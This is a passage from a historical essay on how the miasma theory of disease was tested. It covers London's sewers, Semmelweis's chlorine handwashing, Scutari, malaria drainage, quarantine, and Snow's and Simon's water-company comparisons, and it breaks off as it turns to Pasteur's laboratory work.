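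The Great Stink also tested the miasma theory, since the air was the foulest Londoners could remember. Barnes, a doctor in Shoreditch, had asked for such a test the year before in *Is the Thames Pernicious?* He pointed out that engineers were treating the harmful effect of sewage on the river as an axiom that justified "gigantic works", when millions of pounds depended on whether the river raised the death rate.

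The death returns for 1858 were fairly clear evidence against the miasma theory. London had 2.356 deaths for every 100 people that year, against an average of 2.425 for 1849–58, and the physician William Budd later used this low mortality to attack the theory. The comparison makes 1858 look healthier than it was, because the average includes two cholera epidemics that killed nearly 25,000 Londoners. Without them the average would be about 2.33, which makes 1858 an ordinary year. Even ordinary mortality was evidence against the theory, especially as the death rate in England as a whole was above its own average.

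Men who worked on the river did not suffer either. *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?* quotes a report on customs officers stationed along the Thames, who had 73 fewer bowel complaints in the four hot months of 1858 than in the same months of 1857. London Museum's *A very smelly summer in the city* states that cholera and typhoid spread quickly that summer, but the customs officers' figures do not show this.

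Believers in miasma could answer that the river was capable of causing an epidemic but that nothing had yet triggered one. *The Thames*, a journal note of July 1858, took a middle position. It argued that a dirty river would not produce cholera unless somebody brought the cholera poison to it, and that the main risk was fever in people who lived near the river and drank from it.

Without waiting for the returns, Parliament passed a law in 18 days that let the Metropolitan Board of Works, London's new public works authority, borrow £3 million and build Bazalgette's sewers. An earlier Act had forbidden the board to let any sewage into the river in or near the capital, but the new one only told it to prevent this "as far as may be practicable". Lord Derby, the prime minister, said it was generally understood that the board would deodorize the sewage before releasing it. If smell was the danger,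 deodorized sewage could drift back into London on the tide and do little harm. Members of Parliament could therefore accept a scheme with outfalls nearer the city, which the engineer Robert Stephenson estimated would cost £3 million, against £6 million for the alternative.

Bazalgette and his colleagues had already rejected deodorizing the sewage with lime and relied instead on distance and the tide. The old sewers could empty only when the river was low, so the next tide carried their contents back upstream. Bazalgette laid large new sewers roughly parallel to the Thames to catch the flow from the old ones before it reached the river. Gravity and steam pumps took it several miles east, to outfalls at Beckton and Crossness. The board released it there around high water, so that the falling tide would carry it towards the sea.

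The cholera epidemic of 1866 killed 5,596 Londoners, nearly all of them in the East End, which Bazalgette described as "just the locality where our main drainage works are not complete". This is good evidence for the sewers, but London's water supply had also changed since the epidemic of 1854, because a law of 1852 made the water companies move their intakes above the tidal part of the Thames and filter their water. In the East End, the sewer was unfinished and the East London Water Company had let unfiltered water into its supply, so the outbreak cannot show how much of the rest of London's safety came from the sewers and how much from the cleaner water.

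The sewers also moved some of the pollution downstream. In 1884 a royal commission found that sewage lingered in the river below the outfalls and that fish had vanished from a 15-mile stretch. The board then began to treat the sewage and ship the solids out to sea. The pollution was serious, but few people drank from that part of the river.

Simon, who came to accept much of Snow's case, warned in 1873 that lime and similar chemicals that destroy the stink of filth "may yet leave all its powers of disease production undiminished".

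### Chlorine in a Vienna maternity ward

One deodorant did save lives, although Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who chose it, was also trying to remove a smell. He worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed the first and midwives the second. Many women in the first clinic died of childbed fever, an infection after birth.

Most explanations of childbed fever at the time blamed something in the city's air. Semmelweis saw that this could not explain why the fever was more common in the first clinic than in the second, because the clinics shared a building and admitted women on alternate days. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the first clinic also caught the fever less often than those who arrived in time.

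In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as those of the dead mothers. Doctors and students in the first clinic often went straight from autopsies to women in labour, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands. They washed with soap, but their hands still smelled, and he took the smell as proof that some of the matter remained. To remove it, he had everyone who came from the autopsy room wash their hands in a chlorine solution from mid-May 1847. He later switched to chlorinated lime because it was cheaper.

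| Period | First clinic: births | Deaths | Death rate | Second clinic: births | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 20,042 | 1,989 | 9.9% | 17,791 | 691 | 3.9% |
| 1848 | 3,556 | 45 | 1.3% | 3,219 | 43 | 1.3% |

The full-year figures for 1848 are much stronger evidence for chlorine than the monthly figures people often cite. That year the first clinic lost no more of its patients than the second, after six years in which it had lost two and a half times as many. The monthly comparison is between April 1847, when 18 per cent of the mothers died, and June, when about 2 per cent did. But April was exceptionally bad, and the rate had also been about 2 per cent in February, before anyone used chlorine.

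Chlorine worked because it kills bacteria, including the streptococci that cause most severe childbed fever. It also breaks down many of the chemicals that smell. Semmelweis used the smell as a sign of infectious matter, and it was a good sign on hands fresh from an autopsy. In 1858, Parliament's attendants put a very similar chemical on the curtains, where it protected nobody from cholera.

Semmelweis's theory was closer to the truth than the atmospheric one, but it was still wrong. He held that any decaying animal matter could cause childbed fever, whereas the disease requires a particular microbe. Yet the theory was broad enough for him to correct his practice. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer lay in the bed where the doctors began their rounds, and most of the women they examined after her died. Semmelweis decided that living patients could also be a source of decaying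 matter, and he made the staff wash between examinations. He would have had more trouble with a doctor who carried streptococci in a healthy throat, where nothing rotted or smelled.

### The hospitals at Scutari

Semmelweis could compare his clinic with a second one in the same building. Nobody had as good a comparison at Scutari, across the Bosporus from Constantinople, where the British army sent its sick and wounded during the Crimean War. Florence Nightingale arrived there with a party of nurses in November 1854. The largest hospital was a converted barracks with blocked sewers beneath it. Its wards were crowded and badly ventilated, and many patients had dysentery.

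The government sent a Sanitary Commission of two doctors, John Sutherland and Hector Gavin, and an engineer, Robert Rawlinson. They reached Scutari early in March 1855. Their workmen flushed and repaired the sewers, carted away rubbish and dead animals, opened the wards to fresh air, limewashed the walls and protected the water supply. The commissioners wanted to purify the air, but much of this work also kept faeces away from the patients' food and water. Thinning the beds made it harder for lice to carry typhus between patients.

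By Nightingale's count, 42.7 per cent of the cases treated at Scutari ended in death in February 1855, and 2.2 per cent in June. She later said that the commission had saved the British army. She also published monthly figures for the whole army in the East, which make the timing look less simple. The last column shows how many men in every 1,000 would have died if a month's rate had continued for a year:

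| 1855 | Average strength | Deaths from epidemic disease | Annual rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32,393 | 2,761 | 1,023 |
| February | 30,919 | 2,120 | 823 |
| March | 30,107 | 1,205 | 480 |
| April | 32,252 | 477 | 177 |
| May | 35,473 | 508 | 172 |
| June | 38,863 | 802 | 248 |

At January's rate, disease would have killed more men in a year than the army contained. But monthly deaths had already fallen by almost a quarter in February, before the commission arrived, and by more than half in March, when it had only just started work. The winter was ending, and food, warm clothing and huts were reaching the camps. Men who arrived at Scutari in April were less starved and frostbitten than those who had arrived in January, and there were fewer of them, so the wards were less crowded.

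During the war, Nightingale blamed the deaths mostly on poor supplies and the men's condition when they reached her. After she began working on the figures with William Farr in 1857, she gave much more weight to the drains, the overcrowding and the bad air. The historian Hugh Small has argued that conditions inside the hospital caused many of the deaths, and that good nursing could do little about them until the commission had done its work.

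Small's view is plausible, because the death rate among Scutari's patients fell by about 95 per cent between February and June, a larger fall than in the army as a whole. Cholera returned to the camps in June and raised the army's losses, yet Scutari's rate stayed low. But the patients in June were not the same kind as in February. To measure the effect of the works, the army would have needed to compare Scutari with a similar but uncleaned hospital treating similar men.

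### Draining marshes

At Scutari the dirt that smelled also carried the disease, but the connection between smell and disease was looser with malaria. In 1717 Giovanni Maria Lancisi, physician to the pope, published a book on the harmful vapours of marshes. He blamed the fevers common around the wetlands near Rome on rotting matter in stagnant water, and advised draining the wetlands. He also suspected that insects from the marshes did some of the harm.

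Drainage helps against malaria because the larvae of *Anopheles* mosquitoes usually need a week or more in water before they can fly, and they die if the ground dries sooner. A believer in miasma and a modern malaria officer would therefore both advise draining many marshes. They would disagree about a clear pool with nothing rotting in it, which should give off little miasma but could still breed mosquitoes, because some species of *Anopheles* prefer clean, sunlit water.

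At the start of the twentieth century, the doctor Malcolm Watson set out to control malaria in Malaya. On the coastal plain, felling the jungle and draining the swamps reduced malaria because the local mosquito bred in shaded pools. In the hills, the same clearing let sunlight onto the streams, where a different species then bred, and malaria increased. Watson knew about mosquitoes and could look for the species responsible, but a follower of Lancisi's miasma theory would have expected open, running water to be healthy.

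In 1900 two British doctors, Louis Sambon and George Low, tested whether marsh air or mosquitoes carried malaria. They lived through the malaria season in a hut in one of the worst districts near Rome, with fine wire screens over the doors and windows. They went out during the day, stayed indoors from sunset to sunrise and took no quinine. The night air of the marsh blew through the screens, but mosquitoes could not get in, and neither man caught malaria. If the air had carried the disease, the screens should have made no difference. Two men are a small sample, though most newcomers who spent a summer there unprotected fell ill.

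### The case against quarantine

The miasma theory also led people to argue against quarantine. If foul air arose locally, a ship with sick people on board posed no danger to a healthy port, and quarantine only shut the sick up in bad air and delayed trade. In 1849 the General Board of Health recommended replacing quarantine with sanitary reform. Merchants had an obvious interest in agreeing, but the board also had evidence that cholera had got past the soldiers Russia, Prussia and Austria used to close roads and borders in 1830 and 1831.

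Those failures showed that the barriers let cholera through, not that it arose locally. Many people who carry the bacterium have mild symptoms or none, so guards could not tell whom to stop, and other travelers evaded them. Rivers could also carry the bacterium past a line of soldiers.

Opponents of quarantine still gave fairly good advice on cholera. Simon wrote in the late 1850s that infected people could probably arrive in any number without starting an epidemic, provided they came only to places with excellent sanitation, "especially as regards the supply of water" and the removal of house refuse. This is close to the modern view, since cholera hardly ever spreads when travellers bring it into countries with safe water and working sewers. But few towns in the 1850s met Simon's condition, and a port that gave up quarantine before it had clean water lost a weak protection and had nothing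 to replace it.

Advice based on miasma was worse for yellow fever. In 1845 a naval steamer, HMS *Eclair*, stopped at Boa Vista in the Cape Verde Islands with fever on board and landed its crew at a small fort. Soldiers who had shared the fort with them fell ill, and an epidemic followed on the island. The navy sent James McWilliam to investigate, and he concluded that the ship had brought the disease. A second naval doctor, Gilbert King, went out later and blamed local conditions. McWilliam's account fits what is now known about yellow fever, which mosquitoes spread by passing the virus from one person to another. Cleaning the island's streets would not have stopped this spread unless it also removed the water where the mosquitoes bred, but keeping the ship well away from the shore might have.

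McWilliam also wrote the 1858 report on the customs officers. He did not generally oppose either side. At Boa Vista he traced the order in which people fell ill, and on the Thames he counted the sick. Both times the evidence went against the miasma theory.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Reason given at the time | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing London's sewers, 1840s | Remove rotting matter from under the streets | Moved filth into a river that supplied drinking water | Probably more cholera, by an unknown amount |
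| Connecting houses in the City to sewers, 1849–54 | Clear foul air from homes | Removed leaking cesspools but sent sewage to the Thames | Cholera mortality 71% lower in the City; possible harm elsewhere |
| Lime in the Thames, 1858 | Destroy the smell | Left fresh sewage flowing into the river | No known benefit to health |
| Bazalgette's sewers, from 1859 | Rid London of the stench | Carried sewage below the city and its water intakes | No cholera epidemic after 1866; cleaner water supplies share the credit |
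| Chlorine handwashing in Vienna, 1847 | Remove matter from corpses, detected by its smell | Killed bacteria on hands | Deaths in the first clinic fell from 9.9% to 1.3% |
| Cleaning Scutari, 1855 | Purify the air of the wards | Kept faeces from food and water; reduced crowding | Deaths fell from 42.7% to 2.2% of cases; better supplies and weather also helped |
| Draining marshes | Stop harmful vapours | Removed breeding places for mosquitoes | Less malaria where the local species needed the marsh |
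| Giving up quarantine | Disease arises from local filth | Let infected people and mosquitoes land | Little harm from cholera where water was safe; dangerous with yellow fever |

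## Households compared: Snow, Simon and London's water

London's drains and sewers changed both the air and the water in the same districts, so nobody could tell from the results which one carried cholera. In 1854, however, about 300,000 people in south London breathed the same air but got their water from two different companies, which had laid pipes in the same streets. Only one company still pumped from the part of the Thames that received the city's sewage. John Snow, then better known for his work on anaesthetics, had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something. He compared death rates among the two companies' customers.

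### Snow's argument from the symptoms

Snow formed his theory before he counted any deaths. He explained in *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855) that he started from the order in which the symptoms appear. A disease that begins with fever or general illness gives no clue to how its cause entered the body, but cholera begins in the gut, often while the patient still feels too well to send for a doctor.

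He then argued that the later symptoms followed from the loss of fluid. Chemists had found that water made up 785 parts in 1,000 of healthy blood but only 733 in cholera patients. Snow calculated that this change would require the loss of about a fifth of the blood, or five pints in an adult, as fluid with the composition of a cholera stool. That loss was enough to explain the cold skin and the faint pulse. Doctors had also injected weak salt water into the veins of collapsed patients, who sat up and for a time seemed well. Snow thought this could not happen if a poison in the blood was weakening the heart.

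Snow reasoned that if cholera acted only on the gut, the patient had probably swallowed its cause. Since the disease also passed between people, the cause must multiply in the gut and leave in the stools. He added that matter able to reproduce its own kind must have some structure, "most likely that of a cell".

The theory explained some odd facts about who fell ill. Relatives who nursed a patient and ate in the same room often caught cholera, while doctors who visited and ate nothing usually escaped. Miners suffered more than any other workers. They spent eight or nine hours at a time in pits without privies and ate there with unwashed hands.

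The argument from symptoms was good but not conclusive, because a poison could enter through the lungs and still act on the gut. Snow did not think that symptoms always showed how a disease entered the body. He wrongly believed that people also swallowed the causes of plague and yellow fever, although those diseases affect the blood. William Budd, a Bristol doctor, published a similar theory of cholera within a month of Snow's in 1849, and announced that the cause was a fungus. Other researchers soon discredited that claim. Eyler suggests that this persuaded Snow to look for evidence in outbreaks instead.

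### The Broad Street pump

On the night of 31 August 1854, cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho. Within ten days, more than 500 people living within 250 yards of one street corner had suffered fatal attacks. Brody, Rip and colleagues note in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* that Snow looked at the water at once because he already had a hypothesis. He suspected the public pump near that corner and inquired into 83 deaths the registrars had recorded in the first three days.

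Of the 83 people whose cholera deaths Snow investigated, 73 had lived nearer to the Broad Street pump than to any other. Sixty-one of them had drunk its water, six had not, as far as anyone knew, and Snow could learn nothing about the other six. Of the ten who had lived nearer to another pump, five came from families that preferred the Broad Street water and three were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump.

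Snow's famous map marks each death with a black bar, and the bars cluster around the pump. He drew it to illustrate his findings. It includes deaths up to 30 September, so it cannot have guided his first inquiry. The map was also weak evidence on its own. The physician E. A. Parkes objected in a review that London had so many wells that any outbreak would probably have had one near its centre. A believer in miasma could also attribute the same cluster of deaths to bad air.

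The exceptions were more useful, because they separated the water from the air:

- A workhouse surrounded on three sides by stricken houses had its own well. Five of its 535 inmates died, when the rate in the nearby streets would have meant more than 100.
- A brewery in Broad Street employed over 70 men, who drank beer and had a separate well. None died.
- A factory in the same street kept two tubs of pump water for its 200 or so workers. Eighteen died.
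- A widow in Hampstead, several miles away, had a bottle of the water brought to her by cart because she liked it. She and a visiting niece drank it and died, although neither Hampstead nor the part of Islington where the niece lived had any cholera at the time.

Snow told the parish authorities what he had found on 7 September, and they had the handle taken off the pump the next day. This is often remembered as the act that stopped the epidemic, but Snow's own table shows otherwise:

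| Date in September | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (handle removed) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fatal attacks | 143 | 116 | 54 | 46 | 36 | 20 | 28 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

About 90 per cent of the fatal attacks with a known date had begun before 8 September, when the pump handle was removed, and more than three-quarters of the residents had left the worst streets. Snow wrote that it was "impossible to decide" whether the well was still dangerous by then. Removing the handle was sensible and may have prevented later cases, but the decline afterwards was no evidence for his theory, because cases would have fallen just as much if the parish had spread lime in the streets that day instead.

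A parish committee that included Snow later found how sewage could have reached the well. A five-month-old baby at 40 Broad Street had fallen ill with what was probably cholera, and someone had rinsed its nappies over a cesspool in front of the house. Only a few feet of earth and some decayed brickwork separated the cesspool from the well.

The scientific committee of the General Board of Health still rejected Snow's explanation. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998) quote its finding that there was "no reason to adopt this belief" in *A Rivalry of Foulness*. They also note the irony that Snow had learned about the Hampstead widow from a Dr Fraser, who was inspecting Soho's houses for the board.

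### Two companies in the same streets

Snow broke off a larger inquiry to go to Soho. In 1849 the Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company both took their water from the Thames in London. In 1852 Lambeth moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and London's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall kept pumping at Battersea.

Years earlier the companies had competed for customers house by house, so both had pipes in most streets of a large area, and one house often had different water from its neighbours. Landlords usually chose the supplier and paid the bill, and many tenants did not know which company they had. The rivalry had ended before the Lambeth Company moved, and the companies did not exchange customers afterwards. Careful or wealthy families therefore had little chance to switch to the cleaner water. Such switching would have made its customers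 look healthier for reasons other than the water.

This made south London a natural experiment, with similar people sorted into two groups by circumstance. Snow saw that he only needed to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died. He began in Kennington, where 44 people had died by 12 August. Thirty-eight had lived in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, four in houses with Lambeth water and two in houses with wells.

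When residents could not name their water company, Snow took a sample home and added silver nitrate, which turns salt into a visible white solid. The tidal water from Battersea contained about 38 grains of salt a gallon, and the Ditton water about one. Eyler notes that Snow seems to have based the test on one sample from each company, and that the saltiness at Battersea varied widely over time, as Snow later realised. Snow answered such doubts in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), saying he had checked the test in many houses whose supplier he knew from other evidence.

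William Farr, who had given Snow the addresses, was so struck by the Kennington result that he told the local registrars to record the water supply for every later cholera death in south London. The combined figures cover the whole epidemic. The rates here are deaths per 100,000 customers:

| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July to 5 August | 107 | 8 | 13 to 1 |
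| 6 to 26 August | 367 | 48 | 8 to 1 |
| 27 August to 4 November | 917 | 180 | 5 to 1 |

Snow's theory could explain why the gap narrowed. Nearly all the early victims had drunk Thames water, but once ill they could infect their families and neighbours by other routes, whichever company supplied the house. Lambeth customers also ate and drank away from home, where they could be infected.

The comparison had a serious flaw when Snow first published it. He knew how many houses each company supplied in total but not in each district, so he could only compare all of one company's customers with all of the other's. Parkes objected that the two companies' areas differed in height, income and housing. A large part of Southwark and Vauxhall's territory was low, poor and close to the river, and Farr's law of elevation would have predicted more deaths there regardless of the water.

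By 1856 Snow had figures for the separate sub-districts. In the first seven weeks, Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at a higher rate in every sub-district where both companies had a substantial number of customers. In London Road, for example, the rates were 73 and 7 per 10,000. Over the last ten weeks, the Southwark and Vauxhall rate was more than three times the other company's in every district that both served.

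### Simon's matched streets

The most convincing version of the comparison came from John Simon, by then medical officer to the General Board of Health. The board had obtained lists of every house that each company supplied, and its staff matched them with the death registers for both the 1848–49 and the 1853–54 epidemics. Simon, in *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London* (1856), gave these totals for the second epidemic:

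| | Houses | People | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambeth | 24,854 | 166,906 | 611 | 37 |
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 39,726 | 268,171 | 3,476 | 130 |

He answered the objection about different areas in two ways. First, he left out 11 sub-districts where Southwark and Vauxhall was almost the only supplier. That left about 365,000 people, split nearly equally between the two companies, and Lambeth customers still died at less than a third of the rate of Southwark and Vauxhall customers.

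Then, as an illustration, he took 45 streets where the two sets of pipes ran side by side. Each company supplied 1,517 houses there, with about 10,000 residents. Fifty-seven people died in the Lambeth houses and 164 in the others. If the water had made no difference, the 221 deaths should have split about evenly. Cholera deaths cluster, but even if we count every three deaths as one event, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

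### The same houses in two epidemics

Simon could also look back at 1848–49, when both companies had supplied filthy water and Lambeth's was, if anything, the worse. If Lambeth's customers were simply richer, cleaner or better housed, they should have done better then too. In fact they did slightly worse. These are his cholera death rates per 10,000 people for the two groups of houses:

| | 1848–49 | 1853–54 | Change |
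|---|---|---|---|
| Houses with Lambeth water in 1854 | 125 | 37 | −88 |
| Houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water in 1854 | 118 | 130 | +12 |

Investigators now call this kind of comparison difference in differences. They take the change in the group whose circumstances altered and subtract the change in the other group:

(37 − 125) − (130 − 118) = −88 − 12 = −100.

Cleaner water prevented an estimated 100 deaths for every 10,000 people, or about 1,700 among Lambeth's customers in that epidemic. The first subtraction removes the effect of anything about the houses that stayed the same between the epidemics, such as their height above the river. The second removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups alike, such as the severity of the epidemic.

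The method assumes that without the move to Ditton, deaths in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. That is reasonable here, since the people were neighbours and had almost equal death rates to begin with. But Simon thought that the second group's water had become even dirtier by 1853, because London had grown and more sewage was entering the river. The figure of 100 therefore measures the benefit of moving the intake compared with leaving it where the water was getting dirtier.

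Houses whose water had not changed would be a better comparison for estimating the benefit over water as bad as in 1849. Simon had a third group, houses with wells or unidentified supplies, where the death rate fell by about 26 per cent. If Lambeth's customers had followed that trend, their rate would have fallen from 125 to about 93 deaths per 10,000. It actually fell to 37, which still leaves a benefit of about 56 deaths per 10,000. This estimate may be too low, because some houses in the third group may have been taking Lambeth water without acknowledging it.

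The earlier figures are also weak because many houses that had company water in 1854 had used some other source in 1849, and Simon could not separate them from the rest. He followed the same buildings through both epidemics, but not all of them had the same company's water both times.

Snow had already made a rougher before-and-after comparison that did not require matching deaths to houses. In 12 sub-districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, cholera deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In 16 that Lambeth also supplied, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. With rates based on the 1851 population for both years, the difference in differences is about −57 deaths per 10,000 people. Lambeth supplied roughly 55 per cent of the two companies' customers in the mixed area. If the whole benefit went to Lambeth's customers, they had about 100 fewer deaths per 10,000 people, which agrees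 with the estimate from Simon's figures.

### Why bad air could not explain the gap

Air drifts from house to house, so under the miasma theory next-door neighbours should have had much the same risk of cholera. They also lived at the same height above the river and over the same sewers. Simon considered whether cleaner houses could explain the result. He wrote that landlords would then have had to remove sanitary defects within five years from "alternate houses and alternate streets", depending on which company supplied them.

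Cholera deaths also changed across whole districts between 1849 and 1854, although the height of the ground did not. The part of Lambeth beside the river was poor, dirty and crowded, but most of its water came from the Lambeth Company, and its deaths fell from 215 to 49. Battersea was thinly populated and fairly genteel, with clean streets and open space, but it had Southwark and Vauxhall Company water, and its deaths rose from 111 to 171.

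Farr kept part of the older theory by pointing out that water also evaporates indoors, from cisterns, taps and drains, so a house with foul water might have foul air of its own. Everything in Simon's tables was consistent with this, since they showed that something about the water killed people, but not whether the victims drank it or breathed its vapour. The case of the Hampstead widow is better evidence on that point, because the vapour from one bottle is unlikely to have caused two deaths.

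Parkes had a different reason to doubt that people caught cholera by swallowing it. In 1832 some men had tasted or drunk the discharges of cholera patients without falling ill, and in India the women who washed patients' clothes did not seem especially prone to the disease. These objections were fair at the time, but a few volunteers staying well could not show that the discharges were harmless, because stomach acid kills many of the bacteria and not everyone who carries them falls ill.

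### How large was the gap?

Snow put the death rates for the whole epidemic at about 160 and 27 per 10,000, a ratio of 6 to 1. Simon's ratio was 3½ to 1. Snow blamed the difference on unreliable addresses. Many houses in south London had no number or shared one with another house in the street, and poor families often gave the registrar the wrong one. Snow had gone door to door, often trying two or three houses before finding the right one, while the board's staff worked from lists.

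Random mistakes of this kind shrink a real difference. Suppose Snow's rates were correct and the staff recorded 7 per cent of each company's deaths under the other. About 300 deaths would move from Southwark and Vauxhall to Lambeth, but only about 30 the other way, because Lambeth had far fewer deaths. The ratio of the death rates would fall from 6:1 to 3½:1. Snow also noticed that some people who caught cholera in Southwark and Vauxhall houses had died in workhouses with Lambeth water.

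Snow's explanation is plausible, but he hoped for a particular answer when he visited each house, and he had to divide several hundred deaths between the two companies without a record of which one had supplied the water. Simon's lower ratio is safer to quote, and it is easily large enough to show that the water mattered.

Coleman (2020), in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’*, tested Snow's figures both as a difference in differences and as a natural experiment in which households were assigned a water company as if at random. He found that the figures strongly support water as the main cause of cholera and count against the rival theories. In an earlier paper, *Causality in the Time of Cholera* (2018), he had used regression models for count data to judge how far chance could have affected the results, and reached the same conclusion.

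In 2006 Tom Koch and Kenneth Denike had been much more critical, arguing that Snow's 1856 paper contained "critical, conceptual mistakes" as well as errors of arithmetic. Snow had calculated the deaths expected in each sub-district from the number of customers each water company had there, and compared these with the actual deaths. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, replies that Koch and Denike misread the data, altered figures from the original sources and applied an unsuitable test. When he repeated Snow's analysis with modern methods, differences in water supply again accounted for much of the variation in deaths.

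Coleman's charge that Koch and Denike changed the source data is the most damaging, because if true it would invalidate their results whatever test they used. But the case that water spread cholera does not depend on who is right about this paper. Even if Koch and Denike were correct, it would still be necessary to explain why deaths rose where Southwark and Vauxhall had no competitor and fell where Lambeth supplied many of the houses.

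### What Simon concluded

Simon accepted the result completely. He estimated that two-thirds of the 3,476 Southwark and Vauxhall customers who died would have lived if they had received their neighbours' water. He called the episode an experiment on half a million people, in language very like Snow's, but Paneth and colleagues observe that he never mentioned Snow in his report.

Simon did not accept Snow's theory. In 1855 the board's scientific committee, to which he belonged, had held that an unknown epidemic influence travelled the world and acted like a ferment on decaying matter, causing cholera only where the air or water was full of it. The committee thought air mattered more than water in London. Simon now had much stronger evidence about water, and he fitted it into the same theory. Water and air polluted with faeces, he wrote, "equally may breed and convey the poison". Coleman (2022)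 describes moves like this as airborne theories adopting "causal water".

South London could not decide between Simon and Snow, because both expected more cholera where the water contained more sewage. They disagreed about whether ordinary filth was enough:

| | Bad air alone | Simon: a ferment acting on filth in air or water | Snow: matter from cholera patients, swallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with different water | Same death rate | More deaths with dirtier water | More deaths with water that contains patients' waste |
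| A well that takes in sewage throughout an epidemic | No particular effect | Danger for as long as the epidemic lasts | No outbreak until a patient's waste gets in |

Each man thought Broad Street supported him on the second point. Simon doubted that the pump had caused the outbreak, because shallow wells all over London were just as foul. A careful inquiry in Munich had also found no link between well water and cholera. Snow answered in 1856 that the cesspool had been leaking into the Broad Street well for months. Hundreds of people drank the well's water every day, and cholera was already spreading in London, yet the streets nearby had only scattered cases until a patient's waste entered the cesspool. Then more than 500 people fell ill within two or three days.

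Snow's argument was stronger here, because Simon's theory did not explain the sudden change. But the evidence came from a single well, and the registrar had recorded the baby's death as diarrhoea. Snow could also explain away any filthy well that did no harm by saying that no patient's waste had reached it, and he had no test to detect such waste.

Historians disagree about how well Snow handled awkward evidence. Eyler considers him dogmatic by the standards of his time and thinks that Farr, who weighed many possible causes, was more open-minded. Paneth and colleagues admire the narrowness of Snow's theory because it made clear which facts could disprove it. If the brewery workers had been drinking from the pump and stayed well, that would have counted heavily against his theory. The board's theory allowed for cholera in so many circumstances that its inspectors could record the workers'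 good health without explaining it.

John Sutherland, the board's chief inspector, thought the dispute was "really of no great practical value", since everyone agreed that people should stop drinking foul water. He was largely right about the water supply. Simon warned that towns which drained their houses into rivers were poisoning the towns downstream, and he wanted farmers to use the sewage on their fields. This was better than Chadwick's willingness to dirty the Thames, though Simon's advice still rested on a false theory.

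The disagreement mattered more in the sickroom. Someone who agreed with Snow would wash their hands after nursing a patient, keep food away from soiled sheets and treat stools as dangerous even when they had no smell. The board's theory gave no particular reason to do any of this. It also justified spending a good deal of money to spread lime in the streets during the Soho outbreak.

Snow went too far in the other direction. In *On the communication of cholera by impure Thames water* (October 1854), he described how flushed sewers and new water closets had filled the Thames with excrement, then declared that nobody could prevent a disease "except by a correct knowledge of its real cause". But Lind's lemons had already prevented scurvy without that knowledge, and the Lambeth Company's new intake had prevented cholera when few doctors believed Snow.

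### East London in 1866

When cholera returned to London in 1866, Snow had been dead for eight years and most of the city's medical officers still doubted his theory. Farr had gradually become one of its few defenders. In his report on the 1849 epidemic, he called Snow's theory the most important of those he reviewed but did not accept it. After the south London inquiry, he agreed that cholera matter spread widely through water but still believed it entered the body mainly through the lungs.

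Early in the 1866 epidemic, Farr noticed that deaths were concentrated in the East London Water Company's supply area. He published the figures and pressed for an investigation. The company maintained that it no longer used an old reservoir at Old Ford. Inspectors found that the company had been pumping from the reservoir illegally, and that sewage from West Ham's new drains had contaminated it.

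Farr showed that within the company's area the people who received water from Old Ford suffered most. This was evidence against blaming the area's unfinished sewers, as a follower of the miasma theory could have done. The epidemic there also rose and fell differently from earlier ones in London and from the outbreaks in other companies' areas that year. It ended unusually suddenly, which Farr attributed to changes the company made to its supply once he exposed the deaths. This is more persuasive evidence than the removal of the pump handle, although the company made its changes under pressure in the middle of an epidemic, and some of the decline might have happened without them.

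In his report on the epidemic, Farr concluded that cholera came from the discharges of patients. He allowed that it might also spread by contact, through the air and in sewer vapour, but he thought these three routes together had killed no more than 5 Londoners in 10,000. In his view, water had determined where the epidemic was severe. *The Lancet* wrote in 1868 that he had made the case for water "irresistible".

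Farr changed his mind partly because of the evidence from Old Ford, but Eyler points out that his ideas about disease had also been shifting. In the report on 1866 he cited Pasteur's work on fermentation in place of Liebig's, along with the Italian microscopist Filippo Pacini, who had seen tiny bodies in the stools of cholera patients. Farr now thought that his zymotic materials consisted of particles, and he called those of cholera "cholrads". Over the next few years he attributed more and more of the properties of life to such particles, until they differed little from microbes.

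## The laboratory and the slow spread of germ theory

William Farr could call his cholera particles chemical at one time and nearly alive at another, because nobody had separated them from everything else in a patient's stools. Snow's house-by-house count of deaths showed that polluted water killed people, but not what in the water was responsible. From the 1850s onwards, researchers learned to isolate a single kind of microbe, grow it outside the body and use it to make a healthy animal ill. Doctors and health officers took much longer to give up the older ideas, and many fitted microbes into them.

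### Pasteur's yeast and Lister's wounds

Farr had built his zymotic theory on the chemistry of Liebig, who thought that yeast turns sugar into alcohol by passing on its own decomposition. In the late 1850s Louis Pasteur put a trace of yeast into water containing sugar, an ammonium salt and minerals, with almost nothing in it that could rot. The yeast multiplied and the sugar fermented. Pasteur had not studied an illness, but Farr had explained disease by analogy with fermentation, which now seemed to be the work of living things.

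Pasteur then asked where the microbes in spoiled broth came from. He boiled broth in flasks with long, curved necks. Air could get in, but dust settled in the bend, and the broth stayed clear. When he tipped a flask so that the broth touched the dust, microbes soon grew in it. Something carried in the air, rather than the air itself, spoiled the broth. Other experimenters found microbes in hay infusions even after boiling them, which seemed to contradict Pasteur's result until the 1870s, when researchers found that some bacteria form spores that survive boiling.

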